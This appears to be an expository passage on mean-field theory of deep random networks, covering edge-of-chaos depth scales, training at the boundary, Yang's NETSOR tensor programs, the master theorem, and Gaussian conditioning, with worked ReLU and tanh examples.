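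Gradients give a second reason for the same limit. Training sends an error signal backwards through the layers, and each layer multiplies the signal's average square by $\chi_1$. The signal therefore vanishes in a deep ordered network and explodes in a deep chaotic one. To derive this, Schoenholz and colleagues treated the weights in the backward pass as independent of those in the forward pass, although they are the same weights, transposed.

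Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, removes the boundary. Two passes of the same input use different neurons and produce different activations, so $R(1)$ is less than 1 and the depth scale stays finite at every setting. In convolutional networks, *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (2018) finds the same depth scale as in fully connected ones, and explains how to train plain convolutional networks with 10,000 layers.

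### On the boundary

At $\chi_1 = 1$ the gap $\varepsilon = 1-\rho$ does not change to first order, so the next term in the expansion matters. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, gives it for smooth activation functions:

$$\varepsilon_{l+1} \approx \varepsilon_l - \kappa\,\varepsilon_l^2, \qquad \kappa = \tfrac12\,\sigma_w^2\, q^*\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi''(\sqrt{q^*}\,z)^2\big].$$

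The reciprocal $1/\varepsilon_l$ grows by about $\kappa$ per layer, so $\varepsilon_l$ approaches $1/(\kappa l)$ whatever its starting value. Inputs therefore still merge on the boundary, but much more slowly than in the ordered network. After 100 layers, the gap is about 0.04 in the table's boundary network, where $\kappa$ is 0.27, and of order $10^{-10}$ in the ordered network.

ReLU with $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ and no biases is also on the boundary, because its slope is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, which gives $\chi_1 = 2 \times 1/2$. Its kink makes the second derivative infinite at zero, so the expansion above does not apply. We can use the angle $\theta = \arccos\rho$ instead. The ReLU formula gives

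$$\cos\theta_{l+1} = \cos\theta_l + \frac{1}{\pi}\big(\sin\theta_l - \theta_l\cos\theta_l\big).$$

For small angles the bracket is about $\theta_l^3/3$ and $\cos\theta$ is about $1-\theta^2/2$, so

$$\theta_{l+1} \approx \theta_l - \frac{\theta_l^2}{3\pi}, \qquad \frac{1}{\theta_{l+1}} \approx \frac{1}{\theta_l} + \frac{1}{3\pi}.$$

The angle therefore shrinks like $3\pi/l$, and

$$1-\rho_l \approx \frac{9\pi^2}{2l^2} \approx \frac{44}{l^2}.$$

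The features of the two orthogonal inputs, which were 53 degrees apart at layer 4, are about 5 degrees apart at layer 100 (correlation 0.996). A deep ReLU network thus maps all inputs to feature vectors that point in nearly the same direction. Di Lillo, Maini and Marinucci (2026), in *Phase Transitions in the Fluctuations of Functionals of Random Neural Networks*, describe the same effect on a sphere of inputs, where the whole random function approaches a constant as depth grows.

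For tanh, the boundary is a curve in the plane of $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$. It starts at $\sigma_w^2 = 1$, $\sigma_b^2 = 0$, where $q^* = 0$ and the variance decays slowly. For small $u$, $\tanh^2 u \approx u^2 - \tfrac23u^4$, and a Gaussian of variance $q$ has fourth moment $3q^2$, so

$$q_{l+1} \approx q_l - 2q_l^2, \qquad q_l \approx \frac{1}{2l}.$$

After 100 layers the variance is about 0.005. For two inputs of equal variance, the covariance shrinks by the same factor $1 - 2q_l$ as the variance at each layer, so their correlation changes only by an amount of order $q_l^2$. The sum of these changes over all layers is finite. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, show that for a class of bounded activation functions with zero second derivative at the origin, including tanh and sine, the limiting correlation at this point still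 depends on the inputs. An infinitely deep tanh network therefore keeps some information about how similar its inputs were, even though its outputs shrink towards zero.

### Activation functions with zero mean

The chaotic phase contains networks whose outputs at different inputs become almost independent. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) shows which activation functions produce them. If the inputs are scaled to have average square 1, there are no biases, and $\sigma_w^2 = 1/\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)^2]$ for a standard Gaussian $z$, then the variance is exactly 1 at every layer. The covariance between two inputs that are not multiples of each other then decays exponentially with depth exactly when $\phi$ is nonlinear and $\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)] = 0$.

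The proof uses the Hermite series again. With this scaling,

$$R(\rho) = \sum_{k=0}^\infty p_k\,\rho^k, \qquad p_k = \frac{a_k^2}{\sum_j a_j^2},$$

and the $p_k$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The first coefficient, $p_0$, is the squared mean of the activation divided by its mean square. If it is positive, then $R(0) > 0$ and the correlation settles at a positive value. If it is zero, every remaining term contains a power of $\rho$, and $|R(\rho)| < |\rho|$ whenever $0 < |\rho| < 1$, because a nonlinear function has some weight on powers above the first. The correlation then shrinks to zero, eventually by a factor of $p_1$ per layer.

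Tanh satisfies the condition because it is an odd function. ReLU does not, but ReLU minus its Gaussian mean, $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, does. Ten layers of ordinary ReLU raise a correlation of 0.5 to about 0.90, while ten layers of the shifted ReLU lower it to about 0.05.

Dunbar and Aaronson wanted such networks for the computational no-coincidence conjecture, which comes from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on explaining the behaviour of AI models. The conjecture concerns a property that almost no random circuit has. It states that every circuit with the property has a short explanation that a fast algorithm can check, and that the algorithm rejects every explanation for 99% of random circuits. If the conjecture is true, rare behaviour leaves a detectable structure inside a circuit; otherwise, inscrutable circuits may be common, perhaps including some inside AI models.

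The original conjecture uses random reversible circuits, whose outputs are nearly independent. Dunbar and Aaronson propose a version for neural networks, which are closer to the systems of interest, but take no position on whether it is true. Their version uses tanh networks of width $n$ with depth proportional to $\log n$. The property in question is that none of the $2^n$ inputs with entries $\pm1$ gives an output with all $n$ entries negative.

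As stated, this property does not look rare enough. If the outputs were independent, each would be all negative with probability $2^{-n}$, so we would expect one such output per network. About 37% of networks would then have none, which is incompatible with the 99% requirement. Looking at only half of the output entries would make the property extremely rare. The independence is also weaker than for reversible circuits, because the theorem gives a dependence between outputs that is polynomially small in the network's size rather than exponentially small.

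### Training at the boundary

In theory, networks should start near $\chi_1 = 1$, but this condition does not determine where on the boundary. A larger $q^*$ makes the network more nonlinear, which it needs to represent complicated functions, but it also increases $\kappa$, so inputs merge faster. In 2026 experiments, Caesar sent 128 pairs of inputs through 40-layer tanh networks and estimated how much information about their original similarity survived. The estimate stayed level until $q^*$ reached 0.1 to 0.3 and then fell. The loss began when $\kappa$ times the depth was about 2, which suggests $q^* = 0.31$ for 32 layers and 0.14 for 96.

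Caesar then trained 100 networks from each of several starting rules, for two passes over MNIST. All had 64 neurons per layer. The mean test accuracies were:

| Starting rule | 32 layers | 96 layers |
|---|---|---|
| tanh, $\sigma_w^2 = 1/3$ (software default) | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| tanh, $\sigma_w^2 = 1$, no biases | 0.944 | 0.713 |
| tanh, boundary point chosen for the depth | 0.951 | 0.893 |
| ReLU, $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ | 0.910 | 0.491 |

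The software default learned nothing, since its accuracy of 0.114 matches always guessing the most common digit in the test set. The other three rules all start the network on the boundary, so starting there is not enough for a network of 96 layers. The rule in the third row also rescales the first layer so that the variance starts at $q^*$, and Caesar attributes the rule's advantage to both changes.

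At this width, the fluctuations that build up in a finite network also matter. Caesar repeated the tanh runs with random orthogonal weight matrices, which reduce these fluctuations, and accuracy at 96 layers was 0.943 for $\sigma_w^2 = 1$ and 0.955 for the chosen boundary point. *Criticality and Saturation in Orthogonal Neural Networks* (Guillen and Gerken, 2026) shows that finite-width corrections level off with depth in tanh networks with orthogonal weights.

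Combette and colleagues connect the limiting correlation to the speed of learning. Gradient descent on an infinitely wide network depends on its neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at another. At the zero-bias end of the boundary, this kernel becomes proportional to the matrix of limiting correlations as depth goes to infinity. For two inputs with limiting correlation 0.9, the matrix has eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1, so the network learns the difference between their outputs 19 times more slowly than the sum. They also simulated sine networks with 512 neurons per layer, using groups of input pairs with starting correlations near $-0.5$, 0 and 0.5. At the critical point, the average correlation of each group stayed close to its predicted value, whereas in the ordered phase the correlations of all the pairs went to 1.

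Mixing activation functions is another way to reach a boundary. Lesser and Chowdhury (2026), in *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, assign each neuron either tanh, which makes a small variance decay, or Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU that makes it grow. In the infinite-width limit, the expected square of the activation is the average of the tanh and Swish values, weighted by the share of neurons using each. At small variance $q$, the expected square is $q/4 + 3q^2/16$ for the standard form of Swish, $x/(1+e^{-x})$, and $q - 2q^2$ for tanh. The quadratic terms cancel when 3/35 of the neurons, or about 9%, use tanh, and a small variance then stays nearly constant from layer to layer. Lesser and Chowdhury trained such networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, and test performance was best near the predicted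 mixture.

Despite such results, starting at the boundary does not guarantee good generalisation, meaning accuracy on new data. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023) cites studies in which it was not sufficient. Caesar's networks also lack normalisation layers, which rescale the activations, and skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. In practice, ReLU networks rely on both.

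## Writing a network as a tensor program, and the master theorem

The derivation of the covariance recursion assumed a fully connected network in which every layer has its own weights. A different architecture would need a new derivation. Tensor programs avoid this by describing a network as a list of elementary operations, with a covariance rule for each. The master theorem guarantees that these rules give the correct limit for any network written in this form.

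### The NETSOR language

Yang calls the basic language NETSOR. A NETSOR program is a fixed list of lines, with no loops or branches. It starts from some input variables, and each line creates one new variable from those above it. Every variable has one of three types:

- An A-var is a random matrix, such as a weight matrix. Its entries are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance $\sigma_W^2/n$.
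- A G-var is a vector with one entry per neuron, whose entries are approximately Gaussian when the layer is wide. Pre-activations and bias vectors are G-vars.
- An H-var is the result of applying a function to one or more G-vars, one coordinate at a time. Activations are H-vars. Every G-var also counts as an H-var, because the function can be the identity.

Three rules create new variables:

| Rule | Operation | Result | Reason for the type |
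|---|---|---|---|
| MatMul | multiply an A-var by an H-var | G-var | each entry is a sum of $n$ small random terms, so it is nearly Gaussian |
| LinComb | add G-vars with constant coefficients | G-var | a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian numbers is Gaussian |
| Nonlin | apply a function of $k$ numbers to $k$ G-vars, coordinate by coordinate | H-var | a function of Gaussian numbers is usually not Gaussian |

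A program can use the same matrix in several MatMul lines, but it cannot transpose a matrix, because a product with a transposed matrix can be far from Gaussian.

Nonlin accepts only G-vars, but this does not limit what a program can compute. For example, if a skip connection adds the activations $\phi(h^1)$ of one layer to the activations $\phi(h^2)$ of the next, a program can apply the single function $\phi(s) + \phi(t)$ to the G-vars $h^1$ and $h^2$. LinComb is unnecessary for a similar reason. Instead of adding a bias and then applying $\phi$, a program can apply $\phi(s+t)$ to the weighted sum and the bias. Yang keeps LinComb for convenience, while *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* drops it.

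### A network with two hidden layers and two inputs

Take a fully connected network with two hidden layers, and two inputs $x$ and $x'$. The program's input variables are the G-vars $W^1x$, $W^1x'$, $b^1$, $b^2$ and $v$, and the A-var $W^2$. The vector $v$ holds the output weights multiplied by $\sqrt n$, so its entries have variance $\sigma_w^2$. The body of the program has ten lines, five for each input:

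| For $x$ | For $x'$ | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h^1(x) := W^1x + b^1$ | $h^1(x') := W^1x' + b^1$ | LinComb | G-var |
| $y^1(x) := \phi(h^1(x))$ | $y^1(x') := \phi(h^1(x'))$ | Nonlin | H-var |
| $\tilde h^2(x) := W^2y^1(x)$ | $\tilde h^2(x') := W^2y^1(x')$ | MatMul | G-var |
| $h^2(x) := \tilde h^2(x) + b^2$ | $h^2(x') := \tilde h^2(x') + b^2$ | LinComb | G-var |
| $y^2(x) := \phi(h^2(x))$ | $y^2(x') := \phi(h^2(x'))$ | Nonlin | H-var |

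The outputs are $v\cdot y^2(x)/\sqrt n$ and $v\cdot y^2(x')/\sqrt n$. The two columns use the same $W^2$, $b^1$ and $b^2$, because a single network processes both inputs.

The program starts from $W^1x$ instead of $x$ because the theory requires random input G-vars and vectors whose length grows with $n$, whereas $x$ is a fixed list of $d$ numbers. With Gaussian weights, the $n$ entries of $W^1x$ are independent and exactly Gaussian at any width. The program depends on the data only through the covariance between the entries of $W^1x$ and $W^1x'$ for the same neuron, which is $\sigma_w^2\,x\cdot x'/d$. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* uses a different convention, in which $x$ is itself a variable of fixed length and $W^1$ is an A-var like the others.

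### The mean and covariance rules

The rules assign a mean $\mu(g)$ to every G-var and a covariance $\Sigma(g,g')$ to every pair of G-vars. The covariance is between the entries of $g$ and $g'$ for the same neuron. For the input G-vars, one specifies a mean $\mu^{\rm in}$ and a covariance $\Sigma^{\rm in}$, and draws the entries independently for each neuron from the corresponding Gaussian. The remaining values follow from the program, line by line. For the means,

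$$\mu(g) = \begin{cases} \mu^{\rm in}(g) & \text{if } g \text{ is an input,}\\ \sum_i a_i\,\mu(g_i) & \text{if } g = \sum_i a_i g_i \text{ (LinComb),}\\ 0 & \text{if } g = Wy \text{ (MatMul).}\end{cases}$$

For the covariances,

$$\Sigma(g,g') = \begin{cases} \Sigma^{\rm in}(g,g') & \text{if } g \text{ and } g' \text{ are both inputs,}\\ \sum_i a_i\,\Sigma(g_i,g') & \text{if } g = \sum_i a_i g_i \text{ (LinComb),}\\ \sum_i a_i\,\Sigma(g,g_i) & \text{if } g' = \sum_i a_i g_i \text{ (LinComb),}\\ \sigma_W^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(Z)\,\bar\phi(Z)\big] & \text{if } g = Wy \text{ and } g' = W\bar y \text{ with the same } W,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

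In the fourth case, $\phi$ and $\bar\phi$ are the functions that produce $y$ and $\bar y$ from earlier G-vars, and $Z$ is a Gaussian vector with mean $\mu$, covariance $\Sigma$ and one entry for each G-var. Both functions use only the entries of $Z$ that belong to earlier G-vars, so the definition is not circular.

The LinComb cases follow from the bilinearity of covariance. The fourth case repeats the calculation used to derive the recursion. The last case applies to two products with different matrices, or to a product and an input. Independent matrices give uncorrelated results even when they multiply the same vector.

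The last case also gives zero covariance between $\tilde h^2(x)$ and $h^1(x)$, although $\tilde h^2(x)$ is computed from $h^1(x)$. Entry 5 of $\tilde h^2(x)$ is a sum over all $n$ neurons of the first layer, each with its own mean-zero weight. Entry 5 of $h^1(x)$ affects only one term of that sum, and the sign of that term is random.

### Running the rules line by line

The ReLU example with biases uses $x = (1,0)$, $x' = (0,1)$, $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ and $\sigma_b^2 = 0.1$. All the program's inputs have mean zero, so the rules give every G-var mean zero. The program has 11 G-vars and therefore 66 covariances, counting variances, but most are zero or do not affect the output.

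The inputs have variances $\Sigma(W^1x,W^1x) = \Sigma(W^1x',W^1x') = 2 \cdot 1/2 = 1$, $\Sigma(b^1,b^1) = \Sigma(b^2,b^2) = 0.1$ and $\Sigma(v,v) = 2$. The covariance $\Sigma(W^1x,W^1x')$ is 0 because $x$ and $x'$ are orthogonal, and the other covariances are 0 because the draws are independent.

*First-layer pre-activations.* Applying the LinComb case to each argument in turn gives four terms:

$$\Sigma(h^1(x),h^1(x')) = \Sigma(W^1x,W^1x') + \Sigma(W^1x,b^1) + \Sigma(b^1,W^1x') + \Sigma(b^1,b^1) = 0.1.$$

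The same expansion gives each pre-activation a variance of $1 + 0.1 = 1.1$.

The first-layer activations are H-vars, which have no entries in $\mu$ or $\Sigma$. The program records only that each is the ReLU of the G-var above it.

The products for $x$ and $x'$ both use $W^2$, so the fourth case applies. The variance is $2 \times 1.1/2 = 1.1$. Substituting the correlation $0.1/1.1 = 0.091$ into the ReLU formula gives the covariance $\Sigma(\tilde h^2(x),\tilde h^2(x')) = 0.402$.

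*Second-layer pre-activations.* The expansion again has four terms. The two that pair a product with $b^2$ are zero, and $\Sigma(b^2,b^2)$ adds 0.1 to the remaining term.

| G-var | Variance | Covariance between $x$ and $x'$ |
|---|---|---|
| $W^1x$ | 1 | 0 |
| $h^1(x)$ | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| $\tilde h^2(x)$ | 1.1 | 0.402 |
| $h^2(x)$ | 1.2 | 0.502 |

The last row matches the values that the recursion gave for the second layer. The agreement is general. In a fully connected network of any depth, the second-layer steps become

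$$\Sigma(h^l(x),h^l(x')) = \Sigma(\tilde h^l(x),\tilde h^l(x')) + \Sigma(b^l,b^l) = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)\phi(z')] + \sigma_b^2,$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the entries of $Z$ for $h^{l-1}(x)$ and $h^{l-1}(x')$. This is the covariance recursion, with $\Sigma(h^l(x),h^l(x'))$ in place of $\Sigma^l(x,x')$.

### The master theorem

So far the rules are only a procedure for producing numbers. The master theorem connects those numbers to actual networks. Let $g^1,\dots,g^M$ be all the G-vars of a program, including the inputs, and write $g^i_\alpha$ for the entry of $g^i$ that belongs to neuron $\alpha$. Suppose that all layers have width $n$, that the input variables have the distributions above, and that every function in a Nonlin line satisfies a growth condition, set out below. Then for every function $\psi$ of $M$ numbers that satisfies the same condition, as $n \to \infty$,

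$$\frac1n\sum_{\alpha=1}^n \psi(g^1_\alpha,\dots,g^M_\alpha) \;\xrightarrow{\text{a.s.}}\; \mathbb{E}\,\psi(Z), \qquad Z \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu,\Sigma).$$

"a.s." stands for "almost surely". If we draw a sequence of networks, one at each width, their averages converge to $\mathbb{E}\,\psi(Z)$ with probability 1.

Golikov (2021), in *Tensor programs*, pictures the G-vars as the columns of a table with $n$ rows, one for each neuron. For averages over the rows, the rows behave like independent draws from the Gaussian $\mathcal{N}(\mu,\Sigma)$. In the example, each row has 11 numbers.

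The choice of $\psi$ determines which property of the network the left-hand side measures. If $\psi$ multiplies ReLU of the entry for $h^2(x)$ by ReLU of the entry for $h^2(x')$, the left-hand side is the empirical covariance of the second layer. If $\psi$ is 1 when both entries are positive and 0 otherwise, it is the share of second-layer neurons that are active on both inputs. The limit of this share is $(\pi-\theta)/2\pi$, where $\cos\theta$ is the correlation between the two Gaussians. Here the correlation is $0.502/1.2 = 0.418$, so the limit is 0.319. In a network of width 1000, about 319 second-layer neurons should be active on both inputs.

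The program must stay the same as $n$ grows, so the theorem covers a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of inputs. *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (Yang, February 2019), which introduced tensor programs, notes that its results therefore do not rigorously justify the large-depth limits used in work on signal propagation.

### Individual neurons and finite width

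The theorem concerns averages over a layer, but a short argument extends it to individual neurons. Relabelling the neurons does not change the distribution of the network, so every row of the table has the same distribution. For a bounded $\psi$, the expected value of $\psi$ at neuron 1 therefore equals the expected value of the average, which converges to $\mathbb{E}\,\psi(Z)$. The same argument applied to products of averages shows that any fixed number of neurons become independent in the limit.

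However, the neurons of a finite network are not independent, because they share the random layer beneath them. In the example, the squares of any two entries of $\tilde h^2(x)$ have a correlation of about $2.5/n$, or 0.0025 at a width of 1000.

The dependence between neurons is negligible for one pair, but a layer of 1000 neurons has 499,500 pairs. The average of the squared entries estimates the variance of the layer. If the neurons were independent, the variance of this average, relative to its squared mean, would be $2/n$. It is about $7/n$ because the shared randomness of the first layer adds $5/n$. At a width of 1000, the average is typically off from its limit by 8.4%, compared with 4.5% for independent neurons. Both errors go to zero as the width grows, so the master theorem holds in either case. However, the theorem doesn't give the rate of convergence, and treating the neurons as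 independent would underestimate the error.

### The output kernel

The network's outputs are single numbers, so an average over neurons does not describe them directly. Their distribution follows from a corollary. Suppose a program has outputs $v\cdot y^1/\sqrt n, \dots, v\cdot y^k/\sqrt n$, where each H-var $y^i$ equals $\phi^i(g^1,\dots,g^M)$. (Here the superscripts number the outputs, not the layers.) Suppose also that the entries of $v$ are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance $\sigma_v^2$, that $v$ is independent of the other inputs, and that no other line uses it. Then the vector of outputs converges in distribution to a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance

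$$K_{ij} = \sigma_v^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi^i(Z)\,\phi^j(Z)\big].$$

The limit follows by the same argument as for a single hidden layer. With everything except $v$ fixed, the outputs are jointly Gaussian with covariance $\sigma_v^2\,y^i\cdot y^j/n$. This covariance is an average over neurons, and by the master theorem it converges to $K_{ij}$.

For the two-layer example, $K$ gives each output a variance of $2 \times 1.2/2 = 1.2$ and the outputs a covariance of 0.667, so their correlation is 0.556. An output bias would add $\sigma_b^2$ to every entry of $K$. Yang's boxed summary of the algorithm for fully connected networks omits $\sigma_b^2$ from its first step, although the program includes the bias $b^1$. Following the box literally would give a correlation of 0.532.

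The Gaussian-process limit depends on the random output weights. If a network averaged the activations of its last layer, the master theorem would apply directly to the output, which would converge to a constant. In the example, that constant is 0.437 for both inputs, the mean of ReLU applied to a Gaussian of variance 1.2.

To obtain a Gaussian process, we write one program that runs the network on any finite set of inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$, with a copy of each line for every input and the same weight matrices and biases throughout. By the corollary, the $N$ outputs are jointly Gaussian in the limit, which is what the definition of a Gaussian process requires. The kernel value for a pair of inputs does not depend on the other inputs, as in the recursion, so the results for different sets are consistent. The same reasoning applies to every architecture expressible in NETSOR, including recurrent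 and convolutional networks.

This form of convergence covers only finite sets of inputs. A statement about the whole function at once, such as the distribution of its maximum over a region, also requires a property called tightness, which Yang does not establish.

### The growth condition

The master theorem requires the functions in Nonlin lines, and the function $\psi$, to be what Yang calls controlled. A function $\phi$ of $k$ numbers is controlled if there are positive constants $C$, $c$ and $\varepsilon$ such that

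$$|\phi(x)| \le e^{C\|x\|^{2-\varepsilon} + c} \quad \text{for all } x.$$

The bound can grow faster than an ordinary exponential, but it must grow more slowly than $e^{a\|x\|^2}$ for every $a > 0$. A Gaussian density of variance $q$ falls off like $e^{-x^2/2q}$, so a controlled function has a finite expectation for any variance.

The exponential function $\phi(u) = e^u$ meets the condition, with exponent 1. Its covariance formula is $\mathbb{E}[e^z e^{z'}] = e^{(q + q' + 2c)/2}$, where $q$ and $q'$ are the variances and $c$ is now the covariance. With $\sigma_w^2 = 1$ and no biases, a first-layer variance of 1 grows to 7.4 in the second layer and about 2.6 million in the third. The limit exists at every layer, but such a network would be useless in practice.

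The function $\phi(u) = e^{u^2/10}$ does not meet the condition. Its expected square is $1/\sqrt{1 - 0.4q}$, which is finite only for $q < 2.5$. With $\sigma_w^2 = 1$, no biases and a first-layer variance of 1, the variance rises slowly to 2.4 at layer 11, then jumps to 4.5 at layer 12 and is infinite at layer 13. The condition rules out such failures at any depth and weight variance.

The condition does not require smoothness or even continuity, so a step function satisfies it. This makes the theorem considerably broader than the result of Matthews and colleagues, which requires a continuous activation function with at most linear growth. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* instead requires Lipschitz functions, whose slopes are bounded. This excludes the step function, the exponential and $u^2$, but the paper gives explicit error bounds, which the master theorem lacks.

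### The two papers of 2019

The February paper already contained a version of the master theorem for programs without transposes, with the same growth condition, and theorems for programs with transposes. *Tensor Programs I*, from October, covers only programs without transposes, but it explains the method in simpler notation and proves the theorem under weaker assumptions.

The main assumption that Yang removed concerns ranks. Take all the vectors that a program multiplies by the same matrix, and form the matrix of their inner products divided by $n$. The February paper assumed that, for large $n$, this matrix has the same rank as its limit. The proof needs something like this because it uses the pseudoinverse of the matrix, a generalised inverse that also exists for singular matrices. The pseudoinverse can jump when the rank drops. For example, the matrix

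$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1/n \end{pmatrix}$$

has rank 2 at every width, and its inverse has an entry equal to $n$, which grows without bound. Its limit has rank 1 and a pseudoinverse with no entry larger than 1.

*Tensor Programs I* proves that if some of the H-vars in a NETSOR program with controlled functions satisfy a linear relation in the limit, they satisfy the same relation exactly at every sufficiently large width. For instance, in a ReLU network without biases, the activations for the input $2x$ are exactly twice those for $x$, so their matrix of inner products has rank 1 both at finite width and in the limit. The theorem therefore no longer needs a separate assumption about ranks. The version for NETSOR$^+$, an extended language in which a function may depend on averages over a layer, as layer normalisation and attention require, still needs that assumption.

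*Tensor Programs I* also relaxes the condition on widths. It requires only that the smallest width go to infinity, while the February version requires the ratio of any two widths to approach a positive constant. The covariance rules stay the same, with each weight variance divided by the width of the layer feeding into those weights.

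## Reused weight matrices and their transposes

A tensor program may multiply several vectors by the same random matrix, and by the master theorem the covariance rules still give the right limit. The derivation of the covariance recursion does not cover this case, because it assumes fresh weights at every layer. The proof of the theorem instead calculates how knowing a few of a matrix's products changes its distribution, and how much randomness remains. The same calculation shows why the rules fail when a program also multiplies by the matrix's transpose, as every backward pass in training does, and how to correct them.

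### The distribution of a matrix after one product

Let $W$ be an $n \times n$ matrix whose entries are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance $\sigma_W^2/n$, and suppose a program has computed $g = Wy$. Each row of $W$ then satisfies a linear equation, $\sum_\beta W_{\alpha\beta}\,y_\beta = g_\alpha$. Given $g$, the entry $W_{\alpha\beta}$ has mean $g_\alpha y_\beta/\|y\|^2$ instead of zero.

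If the entries of $y$ and $g$ are of order 1, this mean is of order $1/n$, while the entry's standard deviation is about $\sigma_W/\sqrt n$. At a width of 10,000 with $\sigma_W = 1$, the mean is about 0.0001 and the standard deviation 0.01, so no single entry looks unusual. However, the means in a row are proportional to the entries of $y$, so their effects add up whenever the program multiplies $W$ by a vector that overlaps with $y$. If it multiplies $W$ by $y$ again, the result is exactly $g$.

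To find the exact distribution, split each row of $W$ into a component along $y$ and a component perpendicular to $y$. For a Gaussian vector with independent entries of equal variance, these components are independent. The product $g$ determines the component along $y$ and carries no information about the perpendicular one. Given $g$, therefore,

$$W \stackrel{d}{=} \frac{g\,y^\top}{\|y\|^2} + \tilde W\left(I - \frac{y\,y^\top}{\|y\|^2}\right),$$

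where $\tilde W$ is a new draw of the matrix, independent of everything so far, and $\stackrel{d}{=}$ means that the two sides have the same distribution. This is Gaussian conditioning for a single product. If the program next multiplies $W$ by a vector $\bar y$, the result is

$$W\bar y \stackrel{d}{=} c\,g + \tilde W(\bar y - c\,y), \qquad c = \frac{y\cdot\bar y}{\|y\|^2}.$$

The earlier product fixes the first term. The second term is a fresh Gaussian vector with independent entries of variance $\sigma_W^2\|\bar y - c\,y\|^2/n$. The formula holds even if $\bar y$ depends on $g$, as it does in a recurrent network, because conditioning on $g$ makes $\bar y$ constant.

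For example, suppose $\sigma_W^2 = 1$, $y$ and $\bar y$ both have average square 1, and $y\cdot\bar y/n = 0.6$. Then $W\bar y$ is $0.6\,g$ plus fresh noise of variance $1 - 0.36 = 0.64$. Its entries have variance $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$ and covariance 0.6 with the corresponding entries of $g$, matching the covariance rule for two products with the same matrix.

After several products the formula has the same form. Let the columns of $Y$ be the vectors $y^1,\dots,y^r$ that the program has already multiplied by $W$, and let the columns of $G = WY$ be the results $g^1,\dots,g^r$. Then

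$$W\bar y \stackrel{d}{=} \sum_{i=1}^r c_i\,g^i + s\,\zeta, \qquad c = \Big(\frac{Y^\top Y}{n}\Big)^{+}\frac{Y^\top\bar y}{n}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{\sigma_W^2}{n}\,\|\bar y - Yc\|^2,$$

where the superscript $+$ denotes the pseudoinverse and $\zeta$ has independent standard Gaussian entries. The coefficients $c_i$ are those of a least-squares regression of $\bar y$ on the earlier vectors, and $s^2$ comes from what the regression leaves over.

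Bayati and Montanari (2010), in *The dynamics of message passing on dense graphs*, credit this technique to Erwin Bolthausen, who developed it for equations from the theory of spin glasses, which are models of disordered magnets. The distribution of the vectors over random draws of the matrix is hard to find, so the technique is to fix the vectors and find the distribution of the matrix given them. This is easier because the vectors impose only linear equations on the matrix, and the distribution of a Gaussian matrix given linear equations has an exact formula.

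### The induction behind the master theorem

The proof is by induction on the G-vars, in the order the program creates them. Suppose the theorem holds for all the G-vars so far, so that the average over neurons of any function that satisfies the growth condition converges to its Gaussian expectation. A LinComb line adds only a fixed function of earlier G-vars, so it needs no new proof. For a MatMul line $\bar g = W\bar y$, the argument has four steps.

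1. Condition on all the earlier G-vars. The vector $\bar y$ is then a constant, and Gaussian conditioning splits $\bar g$ into a combination of earlier products and a fresh Gaussian part.
2. The formulas for $c$ and $s^2$ contain only inner products such as $y^i\cdot y^j/n$ and $y^i\cdot\bar y/n$. Each one is an average over neurons of a function of earlier G-vars, so by the induction hypothesis it converges. The coefficients and the variance therefore converge to constants too.
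3. Given the earlier G-vars, the $n$ entries of $\bar g$ are independent. By a law of large numbers, the average over neurons of any allowed function $\psi$ of all the G-vars, including $\bar g$, is close to its conditional expectation.
4. That conditional expectation is again an average over neurons. At each neuron, the fresh Gaussian number has been integrated out, which leaves a function of the earlier entries only. The induction hypothesis applies to this average and gives its limit.

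This limit is the one in the theorem. If we draw the Gaussian vector $Z$ from the covariance rules, the mean and variance of the entry for $\bar g$, given the earlier entries, follow from the same regression. Under the covariance rule, two products with $W$ have covariance $\sigma_W^2$ times the limiting inner product of the vectors that $W$ multiplied, and the factor $\sigma_W^2$ cancels in the regression coefficients.

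Step 4 replaces $c$ and $s$, which still vary with $n$, by their limits. This is easy to justify if $\psi$ is smooth, but the theorem also covers discontinuous functions. Averaging over the fresh Gaussian part can give a smooth function even when $\psi$ is not smooth. For example, let $\psi$ equal 1 when the new entry is positive and 0 otherwise. Its conditional expectation at a neuron is the probability that a Gaussian with mean $m = \sum_i c_i g^i_\alpha$ and standard deviation $s$ is positive. This probability is a smooth function of $m$ and $s$ for $s > 0$, but not at $s = 0$.

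### Linear relations that hold only in the limit

The induction could therefore fail in two ways. The pseudoinverse in the formula for $c$ may not converge even though the inner products do, and the fresh variance $s^2$ may be positive at every width but zero in the limit. Both problems come from vectors that satisfy a linear relation in the limit but not at finite width.

Take two independent random vectors $y$ and $u$ with average square 1, and suppose that a program could multiply $W$ by $y$, then by $y + u/\sqrt n$, and then by $u$. The matrix of inner products for the first two vectors is approximately

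$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 + 1/n\end{pmatrix},$$

and its inverse has entries of about $n$. The limiting matrix has rank 1, and its pseudoinverse has entries of 1/4. At any finite width, the third product is exactly $\sqrt n$ times the difference between the other two, so it has no fresh variance. Using the limiting inner products would instead give it a fresh variance of $\sigma_W^2$.

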